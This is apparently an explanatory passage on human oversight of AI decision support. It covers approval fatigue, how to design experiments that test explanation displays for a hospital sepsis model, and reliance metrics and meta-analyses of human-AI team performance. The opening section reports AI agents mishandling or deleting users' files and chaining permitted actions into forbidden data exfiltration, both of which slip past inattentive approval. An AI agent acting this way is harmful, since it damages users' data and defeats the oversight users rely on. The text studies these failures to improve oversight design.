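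Approval requests give the user control before an agent acts, but only if she reads and understands them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. People report incidents mainly when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

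Interviews suggest how users stop reading approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner had started paying less attention as the requests became familiar. Another said they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". A third, though, had become more careful after reading horror stories about agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the general problem approval fatigue. It argues that companies design their systems around the points where users should approve actions, but don't consider how users' attention declines over time.

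Users may not notice this decline in themselves. In the first study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people discussed their everyday use of AI. They could describe times when they had checked less carefully, but often they hadn't noticed at the time. Designers therefore can't rely on users to report that they have stopped reading, and should record how quickly users approve requests.

Supervision can still help when the user watches closely. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or default settings that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, which they found tiring. Their narrowed attention also made them less aware of the manipulative designs,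 even those they avoided.

If an agent asked the user about fewer commands, she would have more time to consider each one. A user who spends five minutes on 100 requests has three seconds for each, but if the agent asks only about the five commands that could cause lasting damage, she has a minute for each. The agent can also show a command's effects instead of the command itself. It could first run the command on a copy of the files and then tell the user that the command would delete 312 of them.

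Choosing the five requests is difficult, because individually harmless actions can add up to a harmful result. An agent might have permission to read customer records and to send email, but not to send the records outside the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the new request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. A user who saw only the request to send an email would have to remember that the agent had opened the customer records 50 steps earlier.

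## Testing whether a display improves decisions

Many displays that seemed helpful made no measurable difference to people's decisions, and a few made their decisions worse. A designer therefore has to test a new display before relying on it. In the usual experiment, people judge cases with known answers, and the designer compares how often they are right with and without the display.

### Setting up the test

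A hospital that wants to test a display for its sepsis model could proceed as follows.

1. It recruits physicians who would use the model and takes cases from its own records.
2. It makes sure that the cases include enough of the model's mistakes.
3. It asks each physician for a judgement before she sees the model's answer, and again afterwards.
4. It randomly assigns some physicians to see only the model's answer and others to see the answer with the display.
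5. It compares both groups with physicians working alone and with the model alone.

The choice of participants matters because a display can only help people use what they know. A volunteer without medical training won't know that steroids can suppress a fever, so she can't reject a low score for that reason. A test on such volunteers could miss a benefit that physicians would get. Cases on a screen also leave out the patient, and a physician might see from the patient's appearance that the model is wrong.

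The test needs cases the model gets wrong, because only they can reveal overreliance. In 100 of the thousand cases, the physician is right and the model is wrong. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the display reduces how often she gives up her right answer in such cases from 60% to 50%. By a standard calculation, each group must judge about 385 of them for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since only one case in ten is of this kind, each group needs about 3,850 cases in total, or about 96 physicians with 40 cases each. The number actually needed is higher, because answers from the same physician tend to be alike.

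The hospital could save effort by choosing test cases so that half of the model's answers are wrong, but the total score could then mislead. Suppose a display lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right answers by 5. In a test with 500 wrong and 500 right answers, people would accept 100 fewer wrong answers and 25 fewer right ones. On a ward where only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, they would accept 10 fewer wrong answers and about 48 fewer right ones. The hospital should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately and recalculate the total using the real error rate. The recalculated total may still be inaccurate, because people who see many mistakes during the test may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

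If a physician answers only after seeing the model's advice, the hospital can't tell whether she already agreed with the model or changed her mind. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded an answer both before and after the advice. But answering first can reduce overreliance, as the experiments with cognitive forcing found, and on the ward a physician may see the alert before forming a view.

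Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the advice and those who saw it at once. However, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* found that the best results the two groups could have achieved differed, which makes the comparison less certain. A hospital can deal with this by adding a group of physicians who see the advice immediately.

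Suppose the test on 1,000 cases gives these results.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 700 |
| Model alone | 800 |
| Physician with the model's answer | 820 |
| Physician with the model's answer and the display | 820 |

If the hospital had not tested physicians alone, it wouldn't know whether the model helped them. If it had not tested the model alone, a display that raised physicians from 700 to 780 would look like a success, even though always following the model would be better. If it had not tested physicians who saw only the model's answer, it would credit the display with complementary performance that physicians achieved without the display.

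### Measuring reliance

The two groups of physicians who saw the model's answer have the same score but made different mistakes.

| First answers | Answer only | Answer and display |
|---|---|---|
| Both right: physician stays right | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Only the model right: physician adopts its answer | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Only the physician right: she keeps her answer | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
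| Both wrong: physician corrects the mistake | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| **Total right** | **820** | **820** |

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that show this difference. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the model is right. The display raises it from 80% to 90%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right keeps her answer when the model is wrong. The display lowers it from 60% to 40%, so physicians who see the display overrely on the model in 60% of these cases.

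A designer who reported only relative AI reliance would conclude that the display worked. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than giving no explanation. Both effects were very uncertain in size, with plausible values from 0.3% to about 33% for the gain and from 1% to about 25% for the loss.

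A combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, they found no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. In one comparison, people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

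Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten used an older approach that counts every wrong model answer the user accepts as overreliance. Under the older approach, overreliance in the example is 70% without the display (140 of 200) and 80% with it (160 of 200). Both figures include the 100 cases where the physician had already made the same mistake as the model, so the model did not change her answer.

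Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out those 100 cases, which is a weakness if a display makes people look again at a case. If physicians corrected 10 of the shared mistakes, their total would rise to 830 but neither measure would change. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyse a study of colorectal lesions in which endoscopists did correct 245 of the 1,371 mistakes they had shared with the model. The endoscopists also abandoned 173 right answers on which they and the model had agreed.

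The number of right answers is also a poor measure when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose physicians make 180 mistakes with either of two displays, so their accuracy is the same. With the first display they miss 30 cases of sepsis and raise 150 false alarms, and with the second they miss 60 and raise 120. If a missed case does as much harm as ten false alarms, the mistakes made with the first display do as much harm as 450 false alarms, and those made with the second do as much as 720.

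### Comparing people with an ideal user

Always accepting the model would give 800 right answers, and the upper limit is 900. The physicians with 820 right answers therefore achieved 20 of the 100 possible additional right answers. This standard may be too strict, because reaching 900 would require hindsight.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework* instead compares people with an ideal user, like the one in the umbrella example. The ideal user sees the same cases, along with the model's answers and people's first answers, and chooses between the two answers in each case. The ideal user's score is the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the better of two scores, one from always following the person and one from always following the model, and is 800 here. If the information in the records would let the ideal user reach 850, the physicians have captured 20 of the 50 attainable gains,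 or 40%.

The benchmark is hard to estimate because almost every patient's record is unique. A program that learns the best choice for each past patient separately will memorise the outcomes, so its estimate will be too high. To get a lower estimate, the researchers group similar cases, learn the best choice for each group from part of the data, and test those choices on the rest. The true benchmark should lie between the two estimates.

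An explanation calculated from the case and the model's answer doesn't raise the benchmark, which is the ideal user's score, because the ideal user could have worked out the explanation herself. It can help only by bringing real users closer to that score.

The framework also separates two reasons why people fall short. *Reliance loss* comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses 900 as the benchmark. The physicians with the display followed the model in 240 of the 300 disagreements. An ideal user who had to follow it exactly 240 times would do so in all 200 cases where it was right and 40 where it was wrong, scoring 860. The physicians' shortfall of 80 therefore consists of a reliance loss of 40, from following the model too often, and a discrimination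 loss of 40.

The physicians without the display followed the model in 200 of the 300 disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal user would, so their whole shortfall of 80 comes from choosing the wrong cases. Discrimination loss tends to shrink as people approach accepting everything, because they have fewer choices to get wrong. Someone who always follows the model has no discrimination loss but scores only 800. The lower discrimination loss with the display therefore does not establish that it halved the problem of telling good advice from bad.

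When the researchers applied the framework to Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that people had followed the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions. Advising people to trust the AI less would have improved their decisions only a little, whereas a display that helped them recognise its mistakes could have improved them much more.

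The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of succeeding. Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than people at this task that even the ideal user would have gained little from adding human judgments to the AI's, so no display could have produced much complementary performance. Researchers can check for this problem before the main experiment by having a few people and the model answer the same questions separately.

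### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they like a display is much easier than measuring their decisions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reports that 60 of the 90 studies it covers measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. Buçinca and others warned about such measures in the title of their 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

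Users can even be more satisfied with a display that helps them less. In the later experiment on cognitive forcing, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Checking an answer takes effort, so a display that encourages checking may be less pleasant to use than one that makes the answer sound convincing.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a display improves their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when people saw explanations in addition to a prediction, but their accuracy did not improve. A designer who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped.

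Another problem with trust questionnaires is that a designer who chooses the display with the highest ratings might pick one that draws users away from the underlying evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who more often used the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI slightly more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. This correlation doesn't show that reading the evidence lowered their trust.

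Some researchers instead test whether people can predict what the model will do. This test has right and wrong answers, but it measures how well people understand the model, while a user needs to understand the case. Suppose a loan officer learns that a model refuses everyone with a short credit history. She can predict those refusals without knowing which of the applicants would repay. In the apartment experiments, the people who saw a simple calculation were the best at predicting the model's price but not the best at noticing when it was far too high.

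Ratings don't establish whether a display improves decisions, but they are still useful for finding out why one failed. If physicians can't read a chart or find it too slow to use, they can often explain the problem.

### Results from many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

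To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary. If people's scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the two averages differ by 5 points.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which people did better with AI than alone, so 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the second comparison.

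| Experiments | Result against the better of person and AI (*g*) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Explanation shown | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| Confidence shown | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

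Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a statistically significant difference, but the type of task did. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose between options or estimated numbers (*g* = −0.27). They did better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such comparisons, and the gain could be due to chance.

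Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores and more to how people and AI divide the work. In one experiment they describe, a model labelled the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. Together they labelled 84% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. But only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed divided the work in advance, so there is far less evidence about this approach than about displays.

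Their figures are also weaker evidence against displays than they appear. The experiments with explanations used different tasks, participants and models from those without, and any of these differences could have hidden a benefit. The analysis also grouped all explanations together, so a maze path that anyone can check counted the same as a heatmap that few people can read.

A more direct test compares people who saw a model's answer with an explanation to people who saw only the answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined such studies and found that explanations added little to the benefit of the answer itself. The type of explanation alone made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit comes from weak experiments. A small average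 gain could still include displays that help a great deal and others that do harm.

### Why it matters who is better alone

The strongest pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data is that a person working with an AI tends to do better than either alone when the person is better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. They illustrate this with the experiment on descriptions of AI failures, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

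The pattern can also arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose a physician adopts the model's right answer in half of the cases where only it is right, and gives up her own right answer in a fifth of the cases where only she is right. Of the thousand cases, both are right in 600, only the model in 200 and only the physician in 100, so she scores 600 + 100 + 80 = 780, less than the model's 800. If instead only the model is right in 100 cases and only the physician in 200, the same habits give her 600 + 50 + 160 = 810, more than the 800 she would score alone or the model's 700.

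Campagner and colleagues give a general rule for a person who changes her answer only when she and the model disagree. The pair beats the model alone if she overrules it rightly more often than wrongly, and beats the person alone if she adopts the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. The physicians with the display overruled the model rightly 40 times and wrongly 20 times, so they scored 820 (the model's 800 + 40 − 20). They adopted its right answer 180 times and its wrong answer 60 times, which gives the same total (their own 700 + 180 − 60).

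They tested the rule on seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of this table show relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, calculated from their counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Together | Kept own right answer | Adopted model's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
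| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Clinicians and the model together did better than either alone only in the three tasks where clinicians were at least slightly better than the model. Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the pair fell short in the other four tasks mostly because clinicians followed the model too little. In those tasks, clinicians kept at least 85% of their right answers when the model contradicted them, but adopted only 16% to 41% of the model's right answers when they had been wrong. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people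 from correcting it.

The clinicians beat the model on ulcerative colitis but not on bowel lesions, although they responded to its answers similarly in both tasks. They adopted the model's right answers equally often in both, and kept their own right answers slightly less often for colitis. But colitis was the task where they were better than the model to begin with.

All seven studies asked clinicians for a diagnosis first, which may have encouraged them to stick with it. Five of the studies also used a simulated model. Clinicians adopted the model's right answers most often in the two studies that used a real model, but those studies differed from the rest in too many other ways to show that the real model was the reason. Designers should measure both kinds of mistake before choosing a remedy. A display that made these clinicians more sceptical of the model would probably have made the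 four failures worse.

### How far the results apply

Most of the evidence comes from people who don't do the task for a living. In 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. Such participants are easy to recruit (the studies averaged 309 people each), but they know less than professionals and don't bear the real consequences of a wrong decision. For example, a crowd worker who accepts a bad loan recommendation loses at most a small bonus.

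Seven of the studies also used simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers control how often and where the model is wrong, but the mistakes they invent may be easier or harder to notice than those of a real model. For example, the paths through walls in the maze experiments were unusually easy to spot.

Most studies also observe people only once. A short test could overstate a display's value if people read it because it is new and later stop, or understate it if they learn over time which warnings are useful. A hospital could check for these effects by turning the display on for randomly chosen physicians and comparing their decisions in the first week with those six months later.

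The standard measures suit answers that are either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects. But someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter may keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and delete the rest. Researchers would have to check the claims in the final letter one by one, or have experts who don't know how it was written judge its quality. Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies of generative AI tend not to report how well the AI does alone, so readers can't tell whether the person added anything.

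Newer models have replaced many of those tested in these experiments, which is the most important change since then. Suppose a new sepsis model is right in 980 of the thousand cases and the physician is still right in 700. Suppose also that both are right in 690 cases, only the model in 290, only the physician in 10 and neither in 10. A display that only helps her choose between the two answers can now add at most 10 right decisions to the model's 980. Even if she keeps her own answer in all 10 of those cases, she will do worse than the model alone if she overrules it in 4% of the 290 cases where only the model is right.

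Rarer mistakes also make the display harder to test. The hospital needed 385 cases per group in which only the physician was right. These now make up one case in 100 instead of one in ten, so each group would have to judge 38,500 cases. Selecting a set in which mistakes are more common reduces the number of cases needed, but makes the test less like the ward, where a physician might go weeks without seeing a mistake.

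A display could be worthwhile even if physicians using it are right less often than the model, provided the model's remaining mistakes are dangerous. Suppose the display leads physicians to catch five cases of sepsis that the model missed and to raise 12 additional false alarms. They would make seven fewer correct decisions than the model. But if a missed case does as much harm as ten false alarms, they would prevent harm equal to 50 false alarms and cause only 12.
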